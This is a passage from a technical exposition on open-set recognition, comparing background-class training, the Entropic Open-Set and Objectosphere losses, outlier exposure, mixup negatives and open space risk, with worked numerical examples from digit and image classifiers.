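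Attenberg and colleagues make a similar shift at the end of *Beat the Machine*, where they say that the unknown unknowns their workers discover become known unknowns. By their earlier definition, this cannot happen until somebody changes the model, because the model is just as confident about its mistake after a worker has found it. "Known" here means known to the model's owners, which is close to Rumsfeld's original meaning.

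The class-based meaning lets research groups test different networks on the same unknown unknown classes and compare the results, whereas confident errors differ from network to network. Identifying a confident error also requires the right answer, which is usually unavailable once a network is deployed. Calling low confidence "known" suggests that a network is aware of its own ignorance, which a softmax score cannot show.

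There is a good argument for the confidence-based use in cases like the hate-speech classifier. Every page either contains hate speech or does not, so the training set cannot omit a third class. The classifier can still miss forms of hate speech that its developers never thought of, and Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as a real example. Under the class-based use, such a page is a known known, and that label does not show the classifier's error or the harm to the firm whose ad appears on the page.

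Treating "white dog" as a separate class with no training samples would not make the class-based use fit this case. The right answer for a white dog is still "dog", so the classifier would have to name the class despite having no samples of it. The class would therefore not be unknown unknown, and without a description it would not be unknown known in the sense of Geng and colleagues either.

The two uses therefore cannot be merged into one definition, but both can be kept as separate facts about an input if they have separate names. "Confident error" adequately names what Attenberg and Lakkaraju were looking for, which leaves "unknown unknown" free for classes. With these names, the first row of the table is a confident error on an unknown unknown class, and the last is one on a known known class.

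### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one use. Raju (2025), in *Beat the Machine*, a paper with the same main title as the one from 2011, applies "unknown unknowns" to systematic errors, especially those that a model makes with too much confidence. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) concerns programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards, and there the words refer to situations, or "states", of which the learner is unaware. The learner starts with a set of states it is aware of, and every new state it reaches joins the set:

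$$\mathcal{S}_{t+1} = \mathcal{S}_t \cup \{\text{states visited in the next episode}\}$$

This definition does not involve confidence. It resembles the class-based use, but it depends on whether a state has been reached instead of whether samples of a class have been collected, though a single visit is enough for a state to stop being unknown.

Among classification papers from 2026, *HOPE* follows the class-based use. Chen, Xiao and Fang's title includes the phrase "high-confidence near-known unknowns", which uses a separate word for confidence. These few papers show that both uses are current, but not which is more common.

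*Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* uses "unknown unknowns" to mean classes that are already in the training data under other classes' labels. In the digit reader, this would happen if somebody had labeled images of the letter O as zeros. The letter would not be unknown unknown by the set definition, because it would have samples in training. It would not be known unknown either, because the network would be learning to accept those samples as digits. A search for confident errors could also miss it, because a person checking the predictions might take an O for a zero too and count the network's answer as correct.

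## Training with known unknown classes

A developer with images of letters can use them to train the digit reader in two main ways. One is to add an eleventh output and train the network to give it the highest score for every letter. The other is to keep the ten outputs and train the network to spread its scores evenly over the digits for every letter. Both methods train the network to reject letters. Rejecting Devanagari characters, which were absent from its training data, is a harder test.

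### The background class

Researchers call the extra output a background class or garbage class and train it like any other class. Every letter gets the label "background". Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which for an ordinary classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right label. If the network gives an image of the letter B a score of 0.6 for the digit 8 and 0.3 for background, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the background score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Every deep-learning framework includes this loss, and *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) gives this as one reason the method is so common.

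If the letters greatly outnumber the images of any single digit, a network can reduce its average loss by choosing "background" too often. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, correct for this by weighting each class by $N/(C N_c)$, where $N$ is the number of training samples, $C$ the number of outputs and $N_c$ the number of samples in the class. With 6,000 images of each digit and 60,000 letters, each digit image gets a weight of about 1.82 and each letter about 0.18, so all eleven classes have the same total weight.

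The background class resembles the "none of these" output with a logit fixed at 0, except that the network now learns what the extra logit should be for each image. This lets it learn that a B is not an 8, but only from the examples it receives. Dhamija and colleagues write down the assumption that developers make when they rely on it:

$$P(\mathcal{U} \mid x) \approx 1 \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{D}'_b \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(\mathcal{U} \mid z) > P(c \mid z) \ \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{D}_a,\ c \in \mathcal{C}$$

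Here $\mathcal{D}'_b$ is the set of training letters, $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the set of test samples from unknown unknown classes, and $P(\mathcal{U} \mid x)$ is the background score. The assumption is that if the network confidently rejects the letters it trained on, it will score every unseen character higher as background than as any digit. Nothing in the training procedure ensures this. Dhamija and colleagues say that the assumption holds by construction in most academic object-detection datasets, but that the variety of things to reject outside them is nearly unlimited.

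Training with a background class partly worked in the digit experiment. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network with a background class accepted and correctly classified 75.3% of the digits, compared with 7.8% for the network trained on digits alone. In a plot of the feature vectors, most of the Devanagari characters fell in the region the network had assigned to background. But many others lay near the origin or among the digits, and some of those among the digits received high scores.

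Dhamija and colleagues blame the requirement that all unknown samples share one region of feature space, even when some of them resemble a known class. The geometry of the last layer helps to explain why this is difficult. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the points where the "background" logit exceeds a given digit's logit lie on one side of a flat boundary. The points where it exceeds all ten digit logits form a convex region, meaning that any point between two points in the region also belongs to it. An O looks like a 0, an I looks like a 1, and a W looks like neither, but the network has to move all three into this region and keep every digit out. The earlier layers can usually learn to do this for the letters in the training set. They have not been trained on an unseen character that shares a loop with the 0, so its feature vector may end up near those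 of the zeros.

One possible fix is to give the unknown samples several outputs and use the highest of their logits as the background logit. PROSER does this, and Bisgin and colleagues tested it with between 1 and 100 such outputs. The other approach is to remove the extra output.

### The Entropic Open-Set loss

Dhamija and colleagues start from the idea that if an input is unknown, nothing is known about which digit it resembles. The network should therefore give all the digits the same score. Their Entropic Open-Set loss follows from the ordinary loss once this is written as a target. For an input with target $t_c$ for each class $c$, the general form of the ordinary loss is

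$$J = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} t_c \ln S_c(x)$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the softmax score. For an image of a 7, the target is 1 for the digit 7 and 0 for every other digit, so only one term of the sum remains. For a letter, the target is $1/C$ for every digit. Substituting the two sets of targets gives the two cases of the loss:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\ln S_c(x), & x \text{ is a training sample of known known class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{C} \ln S_c(x), & x \text{ is a training sample of a known unknown class} \end{cases}$$

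With ten digits, a letter that scores 0.1 for each of them costs −ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.30. A letter that scores 0.91 for one digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine costs

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\ln 0.91 + 9 \ln 0.01\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{10}(0.09 + 41.45) \approx 4.15$$

Almost all of this cost comes from the nine low scores. The loss penalises the network for ruling out nine digits when it has no grounds to prefer the tenth. (If the image were a digit and 0.91 were the score for the right class, the cost would be only 0.09.)

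The loss for a letter reaches its minimum of ln 10, about 2.30, only when all ten scores are equal. This follows because the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and ten scores that sum to one always average 0.1. Dhamija and colleagues prove the same result by a longer route. Training approaches this minimum by changing each logit in proportion to the slope of the loss, $S_c - 1/C$. In the example, the slope is 0.81 for the favoured digit and −0.09 for each of the others, so a training step sharply lowers the favoured digit's logit and slightly raises the other nine.

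A network trained this way has no output for "unknown", so it still needs a threshold. If a letter gets equal scores for all ten digits, its highest score is 0.1, and any higher threshold rejects it. The network can also still respond to features that letters share with digits. For example, a B may activate the parts of the network that respond to the loops of an 8, as long as the activity is too weak to favour the 8 over the other digits.

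### The Objectosphere loss

Dhamija and colleagues noticed that the network trained only on digits tended to produce shorter feature vectors for unknown inputs. The average length was 94.9 for test digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters. If the last layer has no added constants, each logit is a weighted sum of the features. A feature vector of length zero then makes every logit zero and every score equal, so shrinking the feature vectors of letters is one way to minimise the Entropic Open-Set loss.

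Any other feature vector that gives all the digits the same logit has the same effect. With two features and ten digits, usually only the zero vector does so. With 1,024 features, requiring equal logits imposes nine conditions, which leaves at least 1,015 dimensions in which a long vector can still produce equal logits. Dhamija and colleagues worry that such solutions are unstable, because a small change in the features could quickly favour one class.

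Their Objectosphere loss adds a second term to remove them:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2, & x \text{ is from a known known class} \\[2pt] \lVert F(x) \rVert^2, & x \text{ is from a known unknown class} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lVert F(x) \rVert$ is the length of the feature vector, $\xi$ is a minimum length for known samples, and $\lambda$ weights the new term. If $\xi$ is 50, a digit with length 40 adds $100\lambda$ to the loss, a digit with length 60 adds nothing, and a letter with length 3 adds $9\lambda$. Training moves the digits outwards until they pass 50 and moves the letters towards zero, which is now the only point that minimizes a letter's loss.

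On test data, the feature vectors had an average length of 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for Devanagari characters. The Entropic Open-Set loss gave 50.1 and 1.5, so it had already separated the two groups well without acting on length directly. Because length now helps to distinguish the groups, Dhamija and colleagues also tried multiplying each softmax score by the length of the feature vector before applying the threshold. This restores some of the information about the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

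The Objectosphere loss adds two settings to choose, $\lambda$ and $\xi$. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the known unknown classes and checking candidate values on the other half, which requires more training runs. The extra work can still be worthwhile. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used both losses to identify substances from the light they scatter. With thresholds that let through no false positives, the network left 2.37% of the known samples undecided after training with the Entropic Open-Set loss and 0.26% with the Objectosphere loss.

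### Experiments with digits and photographs

Dhamija and colleagues compared four kinds of training on two networks. The smaller network learned the MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as known unknown classes. The larger one learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers used half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as its known unknown classes and the other half only for testing. They also tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

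The table gives the percentage of known samples that each network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown samples.

| Known classes | Unknown test samples | Plain softmax | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | Printed letters | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
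| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

Training with letters clearly helped the digit reader reject scripts and objects that were absent from training. The Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses had a larger advantage over a background class at stricter thresholds. When only 0.1% of the Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, the network with a background class correctly identified 44.0% of the digits, compared with 87.5% for Entropic Open-Set and 91.1% for Objectosphere. The small gap between the two losses means little, because Dhamija and colleagues found that some random starting weights reversed it.

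The results for photographs were much weaker. Both losses beat the background class by less than two percentage points on the other half of CIFAR-100, and even the best network in the table rejected or misclassified nearly two-thirds of the known photographs. On house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than training with no rejected samples at all four reported thresholds. Multiplying the scores by feature length raised the Objectosphere results to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and 54.5% on house numbers. Length matters more here, perhaps because the larger network has 1,024 features and therefore many more ways to give equal scores to a long vector.

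The paper counts all five rows as results on unknown unknown classes, but the printed letters are a doubtful case. The network was trained to reject handwritten letters, and a printed A belongs to the same class as a handwritten one, so the second row mostly measures whether the network still rejects letters in a different style. For known unknown classes, Dhamija and colleagues plot the network's responses to new handwritten letters, whose feature vectors are well separated in length from those of the digits. They do not report comparable percentages for these letters, so readers cannot tell from the table how much performance drops between handwritten letters and Devanagari characters.

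### How much carries over to unseen classes

Bisgin and colleagues measured that drop on ImageNet photographs. In one test, the network had to tell dog breeds apart, with other four-legged animals as known unknown classes and devices, vehicles and food as unknown unknown classes. In a second test, some dog breeds were known known and others known unknown, while other four-legged animals were unknown unknown. None of the test photographs had appeared in training, including those of known unknown classes.

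The figures below are again the percentages of known samples that are accepted and correctly named when the threshold accepts 1% of the unknown samples. KU stands for known unknown and UU for unknown unknown.

| Training | Test 1, KU: other animals | Test 1, UU: objects and food | Test 2, KU: other dogs | Test 2, UU: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 19.1 | 31.9 | 11.0 | 18.9 |
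| Background class | 37.1 | 36.5 | 24.3 | 14.7 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 60.5 | 40.8 | 36.4 | 23.1 |

The known unknown classes were harder for the plain network than the unknown unknown classes because Bisgin and colleagues chose them to resemble the known dogs. The gains from training are therefore more informative than the raw percentages. In the first test, the Entropic Open-Set loss added about 41 percentage points against the animals used in training and about 9 against objects and food. In the second, it added about 25 points against the dogs used in training and about 4 against other animals. Roughly a fifth of the benefit carried over to the unknown unknown classes in the first test and a sixth in the second.

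In the second test, adding a background class more than doubled the result against the dogs used as known unknowns but reduced it against unseen animals from 18.9% to 14.7%, so a developer who had checked only the dogs would have concluded that the training worked.

Bisgin and colleagues also tested a much simpler change, applying the threshold to the highest logit instead of the highest softmax score, and it did as well or better for unseen classes. The plain network, trained without any known unknown samples, then reached 50.3% against objects and food and 28.0% against unseen animals. The Entropic Open-Set network reached 49.6% and 26.6% with the same kind of score. At other thresholds, neither network was consistently ahead. Bisgin and colleagues still recommend the Entropic Open-Set loss when a developer knows which uninteresting inputs to expect, and they found that it improved almost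 every scoring method they combined it with. That advice fits the evidence well, but these two tests give little reason to rely on the loss for classes nobody has sampled.

Koch and colleagues reached a similar result with six kinds of classifier on photographs and faces. They call a test "biased" if it includes known unknown classes and "unbiased" if its only unknown samples come from unseen classes. Training with known unknown samples improved results by up to 30% in the biased tests, but usually by much less in the unbiased ones. It made a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each input with the most similar training samples, worse on unseen CIFAR-100 classes. The neural network did better in both kinds of test when it was trained on known unknown samples with the Entropic Open-Set loss than when it was trained without such samples.

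Their face experiment also shows how unequal class sizes can cause problems. Each known person had three training photographs, while the single background class had 1,070. The network with a background class mostly predicted "unknown", and it did worse than a network without one at all but the strictest thresholds. This did not happen on the two larger datasets, where every class had enough samples.

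### Outlier exposure

A developer who cannot predict which unknown inputs will arrive may instead collect as wide a range of them as possible. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed this for out-of-distribution detection. For a network with softmax scores $f(x)$, their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

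The first term is the average ordinary loss on the known classes. In the second, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ is the collection of outliers and $H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))$ is the cross-entropy between equal scores and the network's scores. ($\mathcal{U}$ here is the uniform distribution, not the set of unknown classes.) This cross-entropy is the same as the second case of the Entropic Open-Set loss. The two methods differ mainly in where the examples come from and what their inventors measured. Dhamija and colleagues used a few chosen classes and counted correctly named digits, while Hendrycks and colleagues used huge general collections and measured only whether the network could tell known inputs from unknown ones.

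The outliers for small photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For larger photographs they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text from Wikipedia articles. The researchers first trained most image networks in the ordinary way, then for ten more rounds with the outliers. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, without adjusting it to the test sets.

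One measure of error is the percentage of known inputs a network wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown inputs. Outlier exposure reduced this error, averaged over several unknown test sets, from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 62.7% to 38.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. It also made a classifier of house-number digits better at rejecting emojis and street-sign letters, although the outliers used in training were mostly natural photographs.

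These large gains show that a network can learn to do more than recognise its own training outliers, but they are weaker evidence about unknown unknown classes in the strict sense. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the outliers separate from the test data, for example by removing every Tiny Images picture that also appears in the CIFAR collections. However, other pictures of the same classes could remain. Nobody has listed what the remaining web pictures contain, so some of the "unseen" test classes may well have had samples in training.

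The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers and obtained an average detection score of 78.5% (the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100% is perfect). The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes hardly helped. Using only 50,000 images from the web collection instead of all of them also made almost no difference.

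Recent papers accept the general argument but are more cautious about how widely it applies. *AP-OOD* (2026) says that developers can seldom find training outliers that fully represent those a detector will encounter in use, and describes a large, diverse collection of outliers as a substitute. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that this substitute can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier it was trained on.

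### Invented examples to reject

Where no suitable outliers exist, a developer can make some. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding random noise to known samples, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Another method trains a generative adversarial network to produce images near the boundaries between known classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this method increased the share of known inputs rejected by mistake from 32.3% to 37.3%, although another measure improved slightly. Further training with real web images then reduced the share to 11.8%.

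Other methods generate feature vectors instead of images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one called VOS, which estimates how the features of each known class are distributed and then samples points from the low-probability regions. According to *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it remains hard to generate synthetic outliers that are both varied and clearly distinct from the known classes.

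The blended samples of Koch and colleagues come from a cheaper technique called mixup:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad y_i \neq y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random mixing proportion between 0.4 and 0.6, and every blend $\tilde{x}$ gets the label "unknown". If a 3 has features (8, 2) and a 7 has features (2, 6), an equal blend has features (5, 4). Training the network to reject this point tightens the boundaries of both digits.

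However, the blend may be in the wrong place. If the features of the 9s lie around (5, 4), the network learns to reject 9s. Koch and colleagues call this the occupation problem. To avoid it, they find the centre of each known class, calculate the average distance between centres, and keep a blend only if it is farther from every centre than a chosen fraction of that average. If the average distance is 10 and the fraction is 0.8, a blend must be more than 8 away from every centre.

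The results on unseen CIFAR-100 classes depended on the classifier. Unfiltered mixup blends made the nearest-neighbour classifier worse, but filtered blends improved its ability to tell known from unknown samples by up to 3.4%. With ten unfiltered blends for each known sample, the neural network accepted and correctly named 54% of the known samples when it accepted 10% of the unknown ones, up from 50% without blends. When it accepted only 1% of the unknown samples, a modest number of blends reduced its performance, and strict filtering did not help. The Extreme Value Machine, which estimates how far each class extends before its neighbours begin, benefited most clearly. It performed better when trained with blends than with genuine known unknown classes.

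That last result is surprising because a blend contains no information about any outside class. Each blend lies on a line between two known samples, so mixup can train a classifier to leave gaps between the digits, which protects it from unknown inputs that fall into those gaps. Mixup offers no direct protection against a Devanagari character whose features lie far outside all the digits, since no blend lands there.

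Koch and colleagues count these blends as known unknown classes, but Dhamija and colleagues define the set as samples of real classes. The training procedure does not settle which view is right, because the loss function takes a feature vector and the label "unknown" in either case.

The set definition is more useful for testing the system. If the digit reader trains only on digits and blends, letters are still absent from training, so a test with letters measures performance on unknown unknown classes. Koch and colleagues take this approach in practice, noting that a test on genuine known unknown classes is not biased if the network trained only on synthetic ones. Calling the blends "synthetic negatives" avoids implying that they move any class from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{B}$. An exception would be a generator that happened to draw a recognisable letter B, because the network would then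 have learned from an example of that letter, even though the image was artificial.

### The choice of examples

Real examples also differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Dhamija and colleagues found that training the digit reader to reject CIFAR photographs made it no more robust to handwritten letters, whereas training it to reject letters did make it more robust to CIFAR photographs. They explain this by the similarity between letters and digits. A network can reject a colour photograph just by detecting that it is not a few strokes on a plain background, but that test does not rule out letters.

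By contrast, general photographs helped the house-number classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues reject letters. House numbers are themselves colour photographs, with walls, shadows and paint around the digits, so a check for plain strokes could not have separated them from the outliers. The classifier also had less room for improvement. When set to reject 95% of the street letters, it wrongly rejected only 6.4% of the house numbers before outlier exposure and 0.1% afterwards.

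Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same kind of shortcut in text. When the known documents and the outliers had obvious formatting differences, the network could reduce the loss by detecting the formatting, and it became a weaker detector. Outliers close to the known data are not always better, though. Giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test inputs but made the network slightly worse at rejecting noise. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the shortcut as overfitting to the covariate shift between datasets, where a detector can learn which collection an image came from without learning anything about which classes are new.

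A fair test therefore has to keep the two sets of outliers well apart. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its outlier datasets into a group near the known data and a group far from it, then trains with one group and tests on the other. It argues that any overlap would let a model memorise features of the test sources and would inflate its results. (The paper also says that the original form of outlier exposure allows partial overlap, but Hendrycks and colleagues define the two sets as disjoint.)

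*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports a case where transfer worked almost perfectly. The task was to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The training examples to reject were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of unusual objects, and the test examples to reject were cars, textures and flowers. A network with a background class gave nearly every leaf a higher familiarity score than nearly every flower. It scored 0.999 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outlier exposure scored 0.826. The plain softmax network scored 0.415, so it usually gave flowers higher familiarity scores than leaves.

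This reverses the finding of Hendrycks and colleagues that a reject class was less effective than equal scores, but differences other than the background class may explain it. Shah's background network used a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax, and that change alone raised the flower score from 0.415 to 0.794, even with no examples to reject in training. The background network also started from general ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure only adjusted a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. Shah treats the background network as an upper bound because it had labelled outliers, yet outlier exposure used the same 1,600 pictures. Leaves are also an unusually narrow set of known classes, and a network that had only learned to recognise a close-up of an apple leaf would pass all three tests. A harder test would use leaves with a disease left out of training.

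The same experiments show that training on outliers can harm performance on the original task. With too much weight on the outliers and a high learning rate, the network began to give all classes nearly equal scores for leaf images as well. Shah could not reliably train a network from scratch with outlier exposure on the 8,527 leaf images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that this could work even better than fine-tuning a trained network.

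Results are more modest when the known classes and the outliers come from the same collection, which removes the easiest shortcuts. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers, then tested on separate datasets. At a true positive rate of 95%, ordinary outlier exposure had a false positive rate of 69.2%, and the paper's own method reduced this to 63.6%. However, the paper's method was worse at ranking known and unknown inputs overall, scoring 80.8% compared with 85.8% for ordinary outlier exposure.

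*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with one that had trained on an outlier set called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it significantly reduced accuracy on the ten known classes and also reduced their accuracy under covariate shift. The paper attributes this to training that makes the network uncertain over a large range of inputs. That range can include images of known classes, such as a photograph of a truck in fog.

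## Guarding against unknown unknown classes

Nobody can train a network to reject samples of a class that is missing from the training set. But a developer can restrict which inputs the network assigns to the known known classes, in the hope that most inputs from unseen classes fall outside them. The simplest way is to reject predictions with low confidence, but networks often assign high confidence to inputs they should reject. A stricter method limits how far each known known class can extend from its training samples. This rejects inputs that look unlike every known known class, but misses those that resemble one.

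### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. According to *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014), he found that the best rule is always a threshold on the posterior probability, the probability of a class given the input. The right threshold depends on the penalty for each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. Naming a class that has probability $p$ then has an expected penalty of $1-p$, which is less than 0.2 only if $p$ is above 0.8. The classifier should therefore reject any input whose most probable class has a probability below 0.8.

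A small example shows which inputs this "reject option" removes. Suppose a reader has to distinguish only 1s from 7s, which are equally common, and reduces each image to a single number $x$. The 1s have a normal distribution centred on −1 and the 7s have one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that an image is a 7 works out as

$$P(7 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

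At $x = 0$, halfway between the classes, this is 0.5. The threshold of 0.8 rejects everything between about −0.69 and 0.69, where the two digits are hard to tell apart, and accepts everything else.

At $x = 5$ the probability of a 7 is 0.99995, compared with 0.88 for an average 7 at $x = 1$. Fewer than four 7s in 100,000 have an $x$ of 5 or more, but 1s are even less likely to, so the calculation is correct as long as every input is a 1 or a 7. If the input is a Devanagari character, that probability is badly misleading, and no probability threshold that accepts ordinary 7s will reject the character. Geng and colleagues warn against confusing the reject option with open-set recognition. The reject option keeps the closed-set assumption and only avoids mistaking one known class for another.

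The problem affects any classifier whose confidence increases with distance from a boundary. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. If the boundary is flat, the SVM assigns everything on one side to the same class, however far away it is. Jain and colleagues trained SVMs on the digits 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten digits. Such SVMs classify about 98% of digits correctly when every test class appeared in training. Their accuracy fell sharply when four classes were missing from training, even though they could reject digits whose estimated probabilities were below a threshold.

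### Bayes' rule over a list of classes

The formula for $P(7 \mid x)$ comes from Bayes' rule, which for a set $\mathcal{C}$ of known known classes reads

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c)\,p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} P(k)\,p(x \mid k)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is how common class $c$ is, and $p(x \mid c)$ is how densely its samples occur around $x$. The denominator should be the total density of inputs around $x$, but it only sums over listed classes. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) points out that the correct sum also has a term for every unknown class, and nobody can calculate those terms without knowing the classes. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) concludes that Bayes' rule cannot be applied directly. It adds that every probability changes whenever a developer adds a class, which makes the probabilities hard to interpret even for existing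 classes.

A good reply to this argument is that Bayes' rule holds for any complete list of possibilities, and a single catch-all class for everything unknown makes the list complete. The denominator then gains the term $P(\mathcal{U})\,p(x \mid \mathcal{U})$. But the developer has to supply both factors, and the answer can depend heavily on $p(x \mid \mathcal{U})$. Suppose that in the example 10% of inputs are unknown, 45% are 1s and 45% are 7s. The table gives the probability of a 7 under different assumptions about where the unknown inputs lie.

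| Assumption about unknown inputs | $P(7 \mid x = 1)$ | $P(7 \mid x = 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 0.86 | 0.012 |
| Spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The assumptions decide the outcome for the distant input but hardly matter for an ordinary 7. If the same 10% is spread over a wide enough range, so little of it falls around $x = 5$ that the few 7s expected there outweigh it. A background class uses training samples instead of a guess, but those samples may not represent unseen classes.

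Jain and colleagues instead leave out the denominator, which is the same for every class and so does not affect which class ranks first. Their method, the $P_I$-SVM, trains one SVM per class to separate it from the other known classes. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the lowest positive scores among the class's own training samples, which belong to the samples nearest the boundary. Statisticians use this distribution to model extreme values, such as the smallest of many measurements. The fitted distribution converts a new input's score into an estimate of how likely the input is to belong to the class. These estimates need not sum to one and can all be low.

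The method still needs a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set to an assumed probability that an input is unknown. The method therefore makes an assumption about how common unknown classes are, but not about where they lie. On the digits, the $P_I$-SVM stayed more accurate than the SVMs with an ordinary threshold as more classes were left out of training.

### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, start from the same difficulty. If nothing is known about a region, it seems fair to treat all labels as equally likely there. But a probability distribution cannot have the same positive value across an infinite space, because its total would be infinite. They therefore measure volume instead. Open space is the region far from the known data, where a classifier has no good basis for naming a class, and open space risk is the share of a class's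 territory that lies there:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier names the class and 0 elsewhere. $\mathcal{O}$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and all the training samples of the class. Bendale and Boult make "far" precise by choosing a radius $r$ and removing a ball of that radius around each of these samples:

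$$\mathcal{O} = S_o \setminus \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

On the number line, a ball is an interval. Suppose the training 7s lie at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and $r$ is 0.5. The space near the training data then runs from 0 to 2. Let $S_o$ run from −100 to 100. If a classifier labels everything above 0 as a 7, that region has length 100, of which 98 is open space. If it labels only the points from −0.5 to 2.5 as 7s, the region has length 3, of which 1 is open space.

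A variant of the measure has the same numerator but divides it by the named space near the training data. The table compares the two measures and shows what happens if $S_o$ runs from −1,000 to 1,000.

| Called a 7 | $S_o$ reaches to | Open space divided by all named space | Open space divided by named space near the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above 0 | 100 | 0.98 | 49 |
| Everything above 0 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 499 |
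| From −0.5 to 2.5 | Either | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Both versions rank the classifiers in the same order, since a share of $R$ corresponds to a ratio of $R/(1-R)$, but the ratio shows an unlimited territory more clearly. The share cannot exceed 1, so the half-line's share barely changes when the ball grows tenfold. The half-line's ratio grows with the ball without limit, while the interval's ratio stays at 0.5.

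Geng and colleagues and *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) both print a formula for open space risk that integrates $f$ in the denominator too, so the denominator counts only space the classifier assigns to the class. However, both describe the risk as a comparison with the whole space, which would give the half-line a risk of only 98/200, or 0.49. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends the measure to several classes by counting all the space the classifier assigns to any of them.

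Authors also disagree about whether the region around known unknown samples counts as open space. Bendale and Boult remove balls only around samples of the class to be named, so the region around the training letters can be open space. Geng and colleagues define open space as the region far from both known known and known unknown samples. If the reader had training letters at 5 and 6, their definition would exclude the stretch from 4.5 to 6.5 from open space, and the half-line's risk would fall from 0.98 to 0.96. The half-line would still be wrong about those letters, but the mistake would count as training error. This definition separates errors that a developer can measure from those that nobody can. Under Bendale and Boult's definition, a given classifier's risk stays the same when a developer adds letters to the training set, which makes it easier to compare systems trained on different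 examples to reject.

### What the measure leaves to the developer

A classifier could reduce its open space risk to zero by naming almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

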